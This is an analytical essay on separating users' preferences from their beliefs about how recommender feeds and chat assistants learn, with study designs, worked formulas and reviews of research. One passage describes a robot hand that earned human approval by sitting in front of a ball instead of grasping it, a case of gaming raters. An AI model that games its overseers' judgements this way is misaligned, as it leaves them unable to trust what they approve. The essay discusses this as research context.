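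Naive listeners choose at random among the songs they enjoy, so the punk fan and the pop fan each choose pop-punk half the time. When someone chooses pop-punk, there is a 50% chance that they want only pop-punk. The service's best guess about the listener is right two-thirds of the time. Listeners who want to teach the service choose the song that best sets them apart. The punk fan chooses punk, the pop fan chooses pop, and only the third listener chooses pop-punk. The service's best guess is then always right, although it still gets just one choice from each person.

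If the service mistakes these teachers for naive listeners, it makes the same guesses but with less confidence than it should, and it may spend time testing whether the pop-punk fan also likes punk. The opposite mistake is more serious. If the service mistakes naive listeners for teachers, it will conclude with certainty that everyone who chooses pop-punk wants nothing else. It will be wrong half the time, and because it is certain, it won't test that conclusion.

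In this example, everyone who teaches the service knows what it will infer from each song. Real users may not, and what they click depends on what they think the platform will infer. Suppose someone watches beard-cutting videos because they believe this will get them more sport. Taken at face value, their viewing suggests an interest in beards. If the platform treats the viewing as an attempt to teach it, but has no information about the person's belief, it can't infer what they want. With that information, it can recommend sport, but the same recommendation would be wrong for someone who watches the videos because they want to trim their beard.

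## Collecting data that separate preference from belief

Someone might watch beard-cutting videos because they want a trim, or because they think watching them will make the feed show more sport. To tell these motives apart, a researcher has to change what people think their viewing does, ask them what they think it does, or give them a way to explain why they watched.

Six kinds of data could help separate users' preferences from their beliefs: sessions that don't train the feed, descriptions of what counts, different prospects of later recommendations, questions about beliefs, later ratings, and controls that let users say what should count. The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues combined early versions of the descriptions and the prospects. Other researchers have collected ratings and tested controls on real feeds. Most of the designs are still proposals, and the percentages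 for the cat-video viewers are calculations, not findings.

In ordinary use, all three viewers watch 73% of cat videos. User A mildly enjoys them and ignores the effect on the later feed, B loves them but wants fewer later, and C finds them tedious but wants more of them later. The pull towards watching is D = e + n × b × v, which adds the enjoyment of this video to the effect the user expects on the later feed.

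### Sessions that don't train the feed

If users believe that the recommender won't learn from a session, b is zero and only enjoyment remains. User A still watches 73% of the time, but B now watches 95% and C only 27%. A researcher could find this out as follows:

1. Recruit people who already use the feed, and tell them that some of their sessions will not affect their recommendations.
2. Fix the list of videos before each session, with cat videos at random positions, so that nothing a person does can change what comes next.
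3. At random, tell the person either that the recommender will learn from the session as usual or that it will receive nothing, and make sure that this is true.
4. Compare how many cat videos each person watches in the two kinds of session.

The unrecorded session measures e, and subtracting e from the ordinary D gives the effect of the later feed, which is −2 for B and +2 for C.

The researcher still needs a result from viewing that participants are told is "unrecorded". An honest study would have each participant's phone count the cat videos they watched, send the researcher only that number and delete the rest. Secret recording would produce the same data once, but it would give participants a good reason not to believe the next promise.

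People already create sessions like this with private browsing and separate accounts. But comparing their private and ordinary viewing would not measure e, because they choose what to open in private. The researcher has to randomly assign videos to sessions.

The design assumes that people believe the promise and that the promise changes only b. It fails if people doubt the promise, keep steering out of habit, or watch more because nobody can see them.

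### Descriptions of what counts

A researcher can also tell people that the effect of watching is larger, instead of removing it. If a user who believed that b was 0.2 learns that watching will count twice as much, b becomes 0.4. User A does not change, B drops to 27%, and C rises to 95%.

The description of how the platform uses feedback should be true. But if the platform learns continuously, treating the two groups' feedback differently would soon make their feeds differ. The platform could avoid this by showing everyone the same fixed list and updating their recommendations only afterwards, giving double weight to views from the people it had told that views would count double.

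Doubling b doubles the effect of the later feed. For B, D falls from 1 to −1, so the effect must have been −2 before the doubling, and e must be 3. An unrecorded session is a second way to find e, and it gives the same answer, so it can be used to check the model. If B watches 73% of the time in ordinary sessions and 95% in unrecorded ones, a researcher can predict in advance that B will watch 27% of the time once B is given the description. If B instead watches 60% of the time, either B didn't believe the description or the formula is wrong.

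"Twice as much" doesn't reveal b itself. A viewer with b = 0.1 and v = −2 would respond exactly as B does. An absolute description can separate them, such as "watching to the end will add four cat videos to your next ten". This sets b to 0.4 whatever the person believed before. With e = 3 from the unrecorded session, B's new D of −1 gives

3 + 10 × 0.4 × v = −1,

so v is −1, and the ordinary D of 1 then requires b to be 0.2. Three kinds of session have supplied three equations for the three unknowns. (This takes n to be 10. If nobody knows n, the sessions still determine e, b and the product n × v, whose sign is enough to decide whether to add cat videos.)

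People can also learn more from a description than the researcher intended. Someone who has never thought that watching matters has a b of zero, and doubling it leaves it at zero. But this person learns from the words "watching will count twice as much" that watching counts, so they may change their behaviour more than B does.

### Different prospects of later recommendations

A researcher can also change n, the number of later videos a choice can affect, without changing b. The researcher tells one group that its choices will shape the next ten videos, a second group that they will shape the next twenty, and a third that they will shape none. The formula multiplies n by b, so doubling n has the same effect as doubling b, and setting n to zero has the same effect as setting b to zero.

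| What the user believes about the session | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (b = 0.2, n = 10) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| The recommender won't learn from it (b = 0) | 73% | 95% | 27% |
| Watching counts twice as much (b = 0.4) | 73% | 27% | 95% |
| It affects no later videos (n = 0) | 73% | 95% | 27% |
| It affects twenty later videos (n = 20) | 73% | 27% | 95% |

Varying n lets the platform record every group in the same way and tell users that it does. Only the consequences differ between groups, so relief at not being watched can't explain a change in behaviour.

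The weakness is that promising recommendations may do more than raise n. For instance, it may make people curious, as it may have done in the music-player experiment. People may also care less about the second ten videos than about the first, in which case doubling n less than doubles its effect.

User A watches 73% of the time in every session, so these sessions provide no information about v for A. They also don't show that A is naive. Someone who steers but doesn't mind how many cat videos come later would produce the same row, and so would someone who believed none of the instructions.

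### Beliefs asked alongside behaviour

A researcher can measure b directly by pausing a user's feed on a cat video and asking how many of the next ten videos will be about cats if the user watches this one to the end, and how many if they scroll past. Someone who answers "four" and "two" has a b of 0.2. Asking for two forecasts is easier than asking how much a view counts, and it doesn't assume that a view counts at all.

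B and C would both give a difference of two, so the researcher can't tell them apart from their answers alone. The answers become useful when combined with an unrecorded session. If the researcher knows that the later feed contributes −2 to B's choice and that B expects two extra cat videos, they can work out that each extra video is worth −1 to B.

This calculation is sensitive to mistakes in what B reports. If B says "one extra" but acts on an expectation of two, the estimate of v doubles to −2. If B says that watching has no effect, no value of v can explain the change in behaviour, and the researcher should suspect a problem with either the answer or the session.

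The questions could also create the belief they are meant to measure. One precaution is to ask a random half of the participants before they browse and the other half afterwards. If the two halves watch different numbers of cat videos, the questions have changed the behaviour.

Questions about motives are easier to answer but less informative. The survey by Peng and colleagues in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) did not distinguish between sincere and insincere ratings that people gave to influence the feed. Asking people a follow-up question about whether they liked the last item they rated for this reason would separate the two.

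### Later ratings of satisfaction

Ratings can measure e and v separately if researchers ask two questions. The day after a session, they could ask whether the person is glad they watched a particular cat video, and whether they want more such videos in their feed, fewer, or about as many as now. B would be glad but want fewer, while C would not be glad but would want more. A's answer to the second question would be the first evidence of A's v, because the answer doesn't depend on A having acted on v.

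Respondents have to give their opinions rather than make further attempts to steer the system. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven large platforms and notes that both surveys and controls have used the phrases "see more" and "see less". Users who see those words may not know whether the platform is asking for an opinion or an instruction, so a study should tell them which.

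Ratings also have more ordinary problems. Workshop participants said that it is hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which may be why one YouTube survey ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". They also got different answers when they asked whether people liked a post than when they asked whether it was good for the world. Platforms survey only a small random sample of users and train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Ratings can therefore show that a recommender misreads its users in general, but a predicted rating is a poor guide to what one person would have said.

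*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) is the best example of what ratings can add. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten from Twitter's algorithm, which ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets at random and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

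Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, but time spent doesn't show how people would rate the tweets. Participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

The ratings don't explain the gap, though. Participants may have engaged with political tweets on impulse or to influence their feeds, and Milli and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought engagement would do. A naive user could also produce the gap, because "Do you want to see tweets like it?" is closer to a question about v than about e, and someone can enjoy an argument about politics without wanting ten more. The study also compares two timelines rather than each person's clicks with their own answers. It took place at one point in time, with about 20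 tweets per person, so it can't show how people would have rated a feed that followed their answers for a month.

Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed by picking the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People's stated preferences may be sincere and still differ from what a platform or a society would choose for them.

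### Controls that let users say what should count

Researchers could avoid much of this inference if B could watch a cat video and mark the view "don't use this", and if C could scroll past one and still ask for more cats. B and C would then no longer believe that watching affects their feeds. B would watch 95% of the time and C 27%, as in an unrecorded session, and their use of the controls would show whether they wanted more cat videos or fewer. Spotify already does part of this by letting listeners exclude a playlist from their taste profile.

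The design depends on people being able to find the control, trusting it, and thinking it worth the effort. If marking a view takes 0.5 in effort and prevents two unwanted cat videos worth −1 each, the net benefit to B is 1.5, and the cat-video formula gives an 82% chance that B marks any given view. If the control is buried in a menu and the effort rises to 3, B marks only 27% of views, so most of B's views look like those of someone who is happy for them to count.

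Cunningham and colleagues report that at most a few percent of users use existing controls other than following accounts, but that one platform raised participation as much as tenfold by making its controls more prominent. They also quote an internal Meta document from 2021 about a setting that hides like counts. Only 0.72% of people switched it on themselves, but when Meta switched it on for people, 35% left it on. Leaving a setting unchanged is therefore weak evidence of what someone wants.

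Self-reported use is higher. According to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Are content controls the answer to helping people curate their online feeds*, written with the British regulator Ofcom, 26% of people say they use controls that reduce sensitive content. That figure covers only one kind of setting, and some people may say they use it when they have only changed it once.

Low use doesn't necessarily mean low interest. Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, asked 75 people whether each of 35 Facebook settings existed. They had made up 11 of them. About half of the respondents did no better than chance. The researchers then asked another 36 people to find real settings on their own accounts, and every one of them struggled with at least one. But when the researchers showed these people the settings on a guided tour, 94%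 changed something. (Having a researcher at one's elbow may have helped.)

Some settings also stop working without the user noticing. Hsu and colleagues recall that people in an earlier study had sorted their Facebook feeds by date, unaware that the site switched back to its own ranking after a while. Facebook would have been wrong to take their silence as a sign that they were content with its ranking again.

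A control can even affect ratings without affecting the feed. *The Illusion of Control* reports that people were more satisfied with a feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked, and that they often blamed themselves for unexpected results. The later experiment by Hsu and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Still, a study that tests a control by asking about satisfaction should include a group whose control does nothing, and tell all participants in advance that their control might not work.

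In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built and tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that lets users write down what they want to see more of or avoid. While they scroll, the extension sometimes asks whether a video fits one of these preferences, and it may suggest a new one after a dislike. Eight people used it for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Seven others used a version in which they had to open a separate page to do any of this.

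The Compass group refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times. The other seven people made one refinement in total, and one of them forgot that the system existed. In the Compass group, 49.3% of videos matched something the person had asked to see, compared with 20.3% in the other group. Barua and colleagues call the results suggestive, which is fair because the study had only 15 people, recruited through personal connections. Part of the difference between the feeds came from videos that Compass itself inserted.

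The written preferences are the useful part of the data for separating preference from belief. When a person watches game clips but writes "avoid video games", the researcher learns something about v that the viewing could not show. The researcher still doesn't know whether the person enjoyed the clips, and would need a rating or an unrecorded session to find e.

Compass also makes YouTube's own records harder to interpret. When too few videos match a request, it searches for some in a background tab, then watches and likes them to get the recommender to respond, automating what strategic users do by hand. YouTube's records then include views and likes that no person made. These may improve the feed, but they would mislead anyone who used the records to study what people enjoy.

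### How many choices a study needs

The size of a study depends mostly on how large a difference it has to detect. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of finding a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist, in either direction. To compare two groups that watch with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is

choices per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

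This gives about 39 independent choices per group to distinguish B's 73% in ordinary sessions from 95% in unrecorded ones, and about 3,300 per group to distinguish 73% from 76%. A difference that small is quite possible. If only one B in seven believed that a session was unrecorded, the average for all of them would rise to about 76%.

The figure of 3,300 choices assumes that the choices are independent, but choices by the same person are correlated, since a cat lover watches one cat video after another. If each person makes 20 choices and any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many choices, which is about 9,600 choices from 480 people in each group.

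Even in a large study, researchers can find no effect if they compare only averages. Imagine a platform with two Bs for every C. In unrecorded sessions, the Bs rise to 95% and the Cs fall to 27%, for an average of 72%. This is almost the same as the ordinary 73%, although everyone has changed their behaviour a great deal. Cen and colleagues mention that opposite reactions could have cancelled out in their experiment. Researchers can address this by asking people some days earlier whether they want more or fewer cat videos, and analysing the two groups separately.

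Following each person through several kinds of session would also work, but 39 choices in each of three kinds comes to 117 cat videos, and even B might tire of them by then. In practice, researchers will have to pool data from similar videos or similar people.

General satisfaction is even harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to a ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting a change of 0.05 would require about 6,300 people per group, so small studies should ask about particular videos instead.

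### Ruling out other explanations

If B watches more in an unrecorded session, the belief that views shape the feed is only one possible reason.

People may have inconsistent preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, although the guest hoped someone would take it away. In the paper's model, when an item appeals to the impulsive part of a person, they go straight to the next item before the thoughtful part can consider leaving. This behaviour doesn't depend on what the person believes about the algorithm, so describing the algorithm differently should not change it.

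However, impulse and steering can occur together. In Shirali's model, people refuse tempting content because they want to steer the platform away from it. In an unrecorded session they have no reason to refuse, so they watch more, just as B does. The session then measures temptation instead of enjoyment. Next-day ratings can help, because B will be glad to have watched and the tempted person may regret it. Records of how often people open the app can also help, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model the thoughtful part of a person makes that decision. Long sessions combined with few visits are therefore a sign of inner conflict.

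Habit causes the opposite error by hiding a real effect. Someone who has skipped cat videos for years may keep skipping them even when the session isn't recorded, just as the players in the ultimatum game kept teaching an AI that had stopped learning. After only one unrecorded session, this person would look naive. Over several weeks, though, the habit should fade and their viewing should rise from 73% towards 95%, while A's stays the same. Researchers could also test an action that nobody has a habit of using, such as a new button.

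Embarrassment is easy to confuse with steering because people often act for both reasons at once. One of Cen and colleagues' respondents avoided embarrassing searches outside incognito mode because they expected to get related advertisements. To separate the two, a study can vary who sees the record of a person's viewing, which matters to someone who is embarrassed, and whether that record affects the feed, which matters to someone who is steering. One group's phones could adjust the feed without sending anything to the company, while another group's views would go to the company but have no effect on the feed.

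Participants may also be trying to please the researcher. If they learn that watching counts for more and take this as a request to watch, they should all watch more. The cat-video formula instead predicts that people who want fewer cat videos will watch less, which a wish to be helpful probably wouldn't cause. To check further, the researcher could mention an action that the study records but the recommender ignores, such as changing the volume. People who want to give the researcher plenty of data might then change the volume more often, but strategic users would have no reason to.

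Finally, some people won't believe what they are told. If only half of the Bs believe that a session is unrecorded, their average rises only to 84%, and the study needs about 210 choices per group instead of 39. Dropping the sceptics is risky because people who trust a platform may differ in other ways from people who don't. It is safer to keep everybody, measure the rise of 11 points, and divide it by the share who believed (one half), which recovers B's 22 points. This works only if the promise had no effect on the sceptics. A better solution is to make the promise easier to believe, for instance by showing people the full list of videos before the session starts, so they can see that nothing they do will change it.

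### The same designs for chat assistants

The designs could also be used with assistants, where a message or a rating can affect later replies in several ways. All of the following are proposals.

A temporary chat is the nearest equivalent of an unrecorded session. Researchers could give people the same tasks, such as planning a week of meals, and randomly assign them to a temporary chat or an ordinary one with memory. Both groups should start with no saved memories, so that the assistant has equally little information about everyone. If people in temporary chats mention their health more often, or ask for things they would not want the assistant to associate with them, then people in ordinary chats are leaving out things they would otherwise say.

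That comparison changes two beliefs at once, because a temporary chat in ChatGPT turns off both memory and training. Four groups would separate them: both settings on, both off, only memory on, and only training on. People who leave out personal details because the assistant might bring them up later should share more when memory is off, while people who worry about what the company does with those details should share more when training is off. Since many people confuse the two settings, the researcher should explain both and ask afterwards what participants thought each one did.

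To study ratings, researchers could build an assistant whose thumbs-up works differently for two groups, and tell each group truthfully how theirs works. In one group, a thumbs-up would change only the replies that person receives later. In the other, it would help train the model that everybody in the study uses. Both groups would rate the same prepared replies, some of them flattering, and report in a separate questionnaire how much they enjoyed each one.

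Suppose someone enjoys being flattered but thinks it is bad for other people. They might tap thumbs-up if told that the rating affects only them and thumbs-down if told that it affects everyone, but give the reply the same score in the questionnaire either way. A company that told users their ratings affected only themselves, then used those ratings to train the model for everyone, would make it flatter people more than its users think it should. A naive user would give the same rating in both groups. The design fails if people don't take in the description, so the assistant should repeat it beside the button.

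A researcher could also easily vary how long people expect to use the assistant, by telling some that they will use it for one task and others that they will use it every day for a month. People who correct it to improve its later replies should do so more often in the second group. Asking people how likely they think a correction is to work, before they type one, would help to distinguish those who see nothing wrong with a reply from those who have given up on correcting the assistant.

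An assistant could also let people say how widely a correction should apply, so the company wouldn't have to guess. After someone asks for a vegan version of a pasta recipe, it could offer three choices: just this recipe, all my recipes, or everyone who asks for pasta. If the choice appeared after every correction, people would soon stop reading it, so the assistant might offer it after one correction in twenty, chosen at random. This sample would still show how often a correction is about the person and how often it is about the reply.

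## Estimating preferences and beliefs together

Suppose a researcher has three kinds of data on user B: choices in ordinary sessions, choices in unrecorded sessions, and B's answer to a question about what watching a cat video does to the feed. A joint estimate fits one model to all three by finding the values of B's preferences (e and v) and dynamics belief (b) that together make the data most probable.

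### Fitting the cat-video model

The model starts with the chance of each choice. For the cat video, this is

chance of watching = 1 / (1 + exp(−D/σ)), where D = e + n × b × v.

The new symbol, σ, is the noise scale, which the earlier examples set to 1. It measures how strongly B's choices depend on influences the researcher can't see. In the general version that Rawat and Rust survey, choices become completely predictable as σ approaches zero.

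Choices reveal only the ratio D/σ. Someone with e = 3, v = −1 and σ = 1 behaves exactly like someone with e = 6, v = −2 and σ = 2. The researcher can therefore set σ to 1, which just fixes the units of enjoyment.

This is harmless only if the noise is the same in every session. Suppose the notice that a session is unrecorded distracts B and doubles σ. B then watches 82% of cat videos instead of 95%. A researcher who still assumes that σ is 1 will estimate e as 1.5 instead of 3, and will miss three-quarters of B's steering. To check for this, the researcher can include some videos that B doesn't mind seeing more or less of later. B should watch these equally often in both kinds of session, so if the rate moves towards 50% in one kind, the noise has changed.

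*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with a similar problem in robots that learn from human demonstrations. It fits the same preferences to two sets of demonstrations but gives each set its own noise levels, because the researchers told people what to pay attention to in only one set.

The researcher then needs data for each unknown. Unrecorded sessions determine e, ordinary sessions determine e + 10 × b × v, and B's answer determines b. The model needs a separate noise term for this answer, since people don't report their beliefs exactly. Asking the question twice, a week apart, would give some idea of how large that noise is.

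The likelihood is the probability of the data under the model, given particular values of the unknowns. Suppose B watches three cat videos in a row in an unrecorded session. With B's true values, the probability of this is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86. With user C's values, which fit B's ordinary sessions equally well, it is about 0.02. Maximising the likelihood means searching for the values of e, b and v that make the probability of all the data together as large as possible.

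If B watches 73 of 100 cat videos in ordinary sessions and 95 of 100 in unrecorded ones, and the researcher takes the stated belief of 0.2 as exact, the best-fitting values are about e = 2.9 and v = −1.0. But even if all the choices are independent, the 95% confidence interval for v is about −1.5 to −0.5. Thirty-nine choices in each kind of session may be enough to show that B is steering, but even a hundred give only a rough estimate of how much B minds extra cat videos.

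Finally, the researcher tests the model by predicting what B will do in a kind of session that the model wasn't fitted to, such as one with a new description of the algorithm. Holding out some of the ordinary clicks instead would be useless, because the explanations for A, B and C all predict that the user will watch 73% of the time.

### Inferring beliefs from a video game

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) estimated what people believed about a system without asking them. They gave people tasks with known goals and assumed they would act sensibly, given their beliefs. If somebody who wants to go left keeps pressing a key that moves them down, they probably think it moves them left.

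Their algorithm uses the same kind of choice formula but compares the total future reward the person expects from each action. Since the goals are known, these expectations depend only on what the person thinks each action does. The algorithm searches for the beliefs that make the person's actions most probable.

Reddy and colleagues used several goals and required the same beliefs to explain the person's behaviour in all of them. With only one goal, a belief that every action leads straight to it would explain anything the person did.

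They first tested the algorithm on simulated users. Some moved around a grid of 49 squares with scrambled arrow keys, and the algorithm's estimates of their beliefs became more accurate as the number of goals increased. Another steered an object as if inertia didn't exist, and the algorithm correctly identified this mistake.

The researchers then used the scrambled keys to test whether they could learn users' unknown goals. A standard method, which assumed that users knew what the keys did, learned the wrong goals. It learned accurate ones when the researchers first estimated users' beliefs from tasks with known goals and gave it those beliefs. Estimating goals and beliefs together from the same behaviour worked better than chance but much worse than estimating beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues connect this weaker performance to Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

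In the experiment with real people, 12 participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often. The algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game, with weaker forces.

The researchers used this estimate to help the players. Software worked out where a player seemed to expect the lander to go next, then fired whichever thruster would take it there. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

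This shows that the estimate was useful, but it doesn't show that the players believed the game was slower than it was. A player who knew the real speed but reacted late might produce much the same record. The assistance also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which could have helped slow players whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know how a system works but plan with a simpler version of it, because exact planning is too demanding.

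### From the lander to the feed

Feed researchers could follow the same order, first learning people's beliefs in tasks with known goals and then using those beliefs to interpret ordinary clicks. For example, they could pay B a small sum for watching a cat video, then offer the same sum for every cat video that appears in the next ten videos. If the payment for watching raises D by 1 and the payment for later videos raises it by 2, B must expect watching to bring two extra cat videos among those ten, so b is 0.2. As with the lander, it would be wise to use several goals, such as getting more cat videos, fewer cat videos or more cooking videos.

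Other parts of the method would be harder to copy. Lander players see the effect of a thruster immediately, and the researchers could run the game's physics themselves. Feed users may wait days for an effect they can't distinguish from chance, and even a good audit gives only a rough idea of how the feed responds. People who are paid to fill a feed with cats may also think about the algorithm more carefully than they do when browsing normally.

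The lander players also seem to have made similar mistakes. Reddy and colleagues trained each player's assistance on the games of earlier players, then checked that the player's own games led to the same estimate. Feed users may disagree much more about what their actions do. If half of them think a search adds four videos and half think it adds none, a pooled model may estimate that users believe it adds two, though none of them do.

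Reddy and colleagues also assume that beliefs stay the same throughout. In the tasks with continuous movement, they describe those beliefs with at most seven numbers. A feed user's beliefs may cover dozens of actions and topics, and could change after one news story.

### Beliefs about what an AI did or will do

Researchers who train AI on human ratings have begun to model the raters' beliefs too. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged it from video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner trained on this approval without a model of the raters' beliefs will learn to put the hand in front of the ball. If its model includes the raters' belief that they saw a grasp, it can treat their approval as approval of grasping.

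The paper is theoretical and acknowledges that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. It shows that a looser model of those beliefs can be enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the person's real beliefs allow, and if feedback would still determine the values under that model. It suggests building such models from large pretrained AI systems, but doesn't test this. The beliefs it considers are about what the AI has done, whereas a dynamics belief is about what the feedback will make the AI do.

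*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to modelling dynamics beliefs. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour.) In one example, a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who expects the trained car to drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road, while someone with the same values who expects it to be clumsy will prefer the longer one. In the paper's choice formula, the value of an action depends on how well the rater thinks the car will drive after training.

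To test whether such beliefs affect ratings, they showed one group a video of the car driving well, a second group a video of it crashing, and a third group neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the third.

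The analysis included 46 people per group. The researchers excluded many of the original 259 participants, mainly for failing attention checks, and counted only answers people gave with extremely high confidence. The effect on ordinary raters could therefore differ. Still, the result suggests that a short video can change ratings by changing what people expect of an AI.

Neither paper estimates preferences and beliefs together from real people's feedback. Dandekar and colleagues mention a method that Gong and Zhang proposed in 2020 for estimating both together when people are wrong about how their environment works.

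### Asking people what they expect

Economists have faced the same problem for much longer. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the player who proposes the split in the ultimatum game. Many proposers offer half, and experimenters have often taken this as a sign of fairness.

Suppose the sum is $10. A selfish proposer who thinks the other player is certain to accept $5, but increasingly likely to reject lower offers, may offer $5. A proposer who cares equally about both players' payoffs may also offer $5. Another selfish proposer, who thinks even a very low offer has a 50% chance of being accepted, will offer $2.50. Four of the six combinations of preferences and expectations in Manski's example lead to an even split.

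A wrong assumption about people's expectations can also hide a preference completely. Manski describes economists who study whether young people choose college for higher earnings. If the economists wrongly assume that students consider their own ability when predicting those earnings, they may conclude that students don't care about earnings at all.

Manski finds it implausible to assume, as researchers usually do, that people's expectations are correct, since students would have to know the answer to a question on which labour economists still disagree. He argues that researchers should instead ask people to state their expectations as probabilities, and combine the answers with data on their choices. The question about how many of the next ten videos will be about cats applies the same idea to a feed.

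Even when nobody has asked users what they believe, researchers may be able to estimate both preferences and beliefs if they make strong enough assumptions. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, use the fact that people have no future to plan for in the last period of a decision problem. People's choices in that period therefore reveal their preferences, much as choices in an unrecorded session do. Researchers can then infer what people expected from how their earlier choices changed as the last period approached.

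A feed has a last period when someone is about to close their account. Suppose B's final session shows that a cat video is worth 3 to B and a cooking video 4. If later cat videos would replace cooking videos, v is 3 − 4 = −1, and the effect of −2 in B's ordinary sessions means b is 0.2. The researcher can find b this way without asking B anything. But the method would fail if B loved both kinds of video and didn't want ten cat videos in a row, because v would then depend on more than the difference in enjoyment.

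The general method also requires that beliefs don't change over time and that the researcher knows how the noise behaves, how much people discount the future, and what they believe about at least one action in one situation. With three possible situations, it needs choices from at least six consecutive periods, or four if they include the final one.

An and colleagues applied their approach to survey data on whether women in the United States worked. They estimated that households with low incomes overestimated the chance that their income would rise, and those with high incomes overestimated the chance that it would fall. In a simulation where households had accurate expectations, women with low and medium household incomes were more likely to work, and those with high household incomes were less likely to. But the beliefs were estimated from choices alone, so they could include the effects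 of anything the model leaves out, such as childcare.

### Splitting up user B's choice

The data on user B now give e = 3, b = 0.2 and v = −1, so the effect B expects on the later feed is −2.

Suppose an audit finds that watching really adds only half a cat video, or 0.05. An informed B would then have a D of 2.5 and watch 92% of the time instead of 73%. The recorded D therefore has three parts:

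1 = 3 (enjoyment) − 0.5 (justified steering) − 1.5 (the mistaken belief).

B has some reason to hold back, since watching does bring slightly more cats. But three-quarters of B's steering is a response to an effect that doesn't exist.

Each part is useful for a different decision. The value of v suggests that the platform should show B fewer cat videos. The enjoyment of 3 means that B will probably like the ones that remain. The −1.5 predicts how much B's behaviour will change if the platform tells users what watching does.

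The split depends on B's answer to the question about beliefs. If B had said "one extra" instead of "two", v would be −2. An informed B would then have a D of 2.0 and watch 88% of the time, and the three parts would be 3, −1 and −1. The table gives the results for four possible answers, with the same clicks and audit.

| Extra cat videos B expects in the next ten | b | v | Justified steering | Mistaken belief | Informed B watches |
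|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a video | 0.05 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 73% |
| One | 0.1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 88% |
| Two | 0.2 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 92% |
| Four | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1.75 | 94% |

Halving the stated belief doubles v, which doubles the justified part of the steering. The justified part is always −2 times the true effect divided by the stated belief, so it would also double in every row if the audit were wrong and the true effect were 0.1 instead of 0.05.

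Despite these errors, enjoyment is 3 in every row, because it comes from the unrecorded session, and v is always negative. The researcher can therefore be fairly confident that B enjoys cat videos and wants fewer of them, but less confident about how strongly B wants fewer. The sign of v would change only if B said that watching brings fewer cat videos while acting on the belief that it brings more.

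Manski suggests letting people who are unsure give a range of probabilities, which would help here too. If B answers "one or two", the researcher can report that v is between −2 and −1 and that an informed B would watch 88% to 92% of the time.

Averaging over many users doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a large group of people just like B all act on a belief of 0.2, but half report 0.1 and half report 0.3. Their average answer is right, but the individual estimates of v are −2 and −0.67, which average −1.33, a third too large. If the researcher has good reason to think that everyone holds the same belief, it is better to average the answers before calculating v. If people's beliefs differ, averaging first would create a different error.

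### Signs of a bad fit

A model that is flexible enough about people's beliefs can fit behaviour that has nothing to do with beliefs. Suppose a naive user enjoys cat videos as much as B does, but has their ordinary sessions on a crowded bus, where about half of their choices are random, and their unrecorded sessions at a quiet desk. They will watch about 73% of cat videos on the bus and 95% at the desk, the same as B. The model will attribute the difference to steering, although this user isn't steering. Randomly assigning both kinds of session to the same places would prevent this error.

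An impossible estimate of b is another warning that the model may be wrong. Suppose B's later ratings imply that v is only −0.1. To explain an effect of −2, b would have to be 2, meaning that B expects one view to add twenty cat videos to the next ten videos. The estimate probably reflects something else, such as embarrassment or a distracting session. If the researcher has asked B what they expect, a large gap between the answer and the estimate suggests the same problem.

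Comparing platforms can also reveal problems with the model. B may have different beliefs about TikTok and YouTube, and v may differ too, because a cat video replaces different things in each feed. But B's enjoyment of the same cat video, e, should be similar on both. If the model estimates e at 3 on one platform and −1 on the other, the difference may come from some feature of the platforms rather than from B's taste. For instance, one app may play the next video automatically, so that watching takes less effort than scrolling past. The researcher can refit the model with the same e for both platforms and see how much worse it fits.

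The most demanding test is a new description of the algorithm. Describing an absolute effect can also test B's stated belief, but some effects test it better than others. If B learns the true effect, half a video in ten, the predictions are 92% for v = −1 and 88% for v = −2, so telling them apart would take hundreds of choices.

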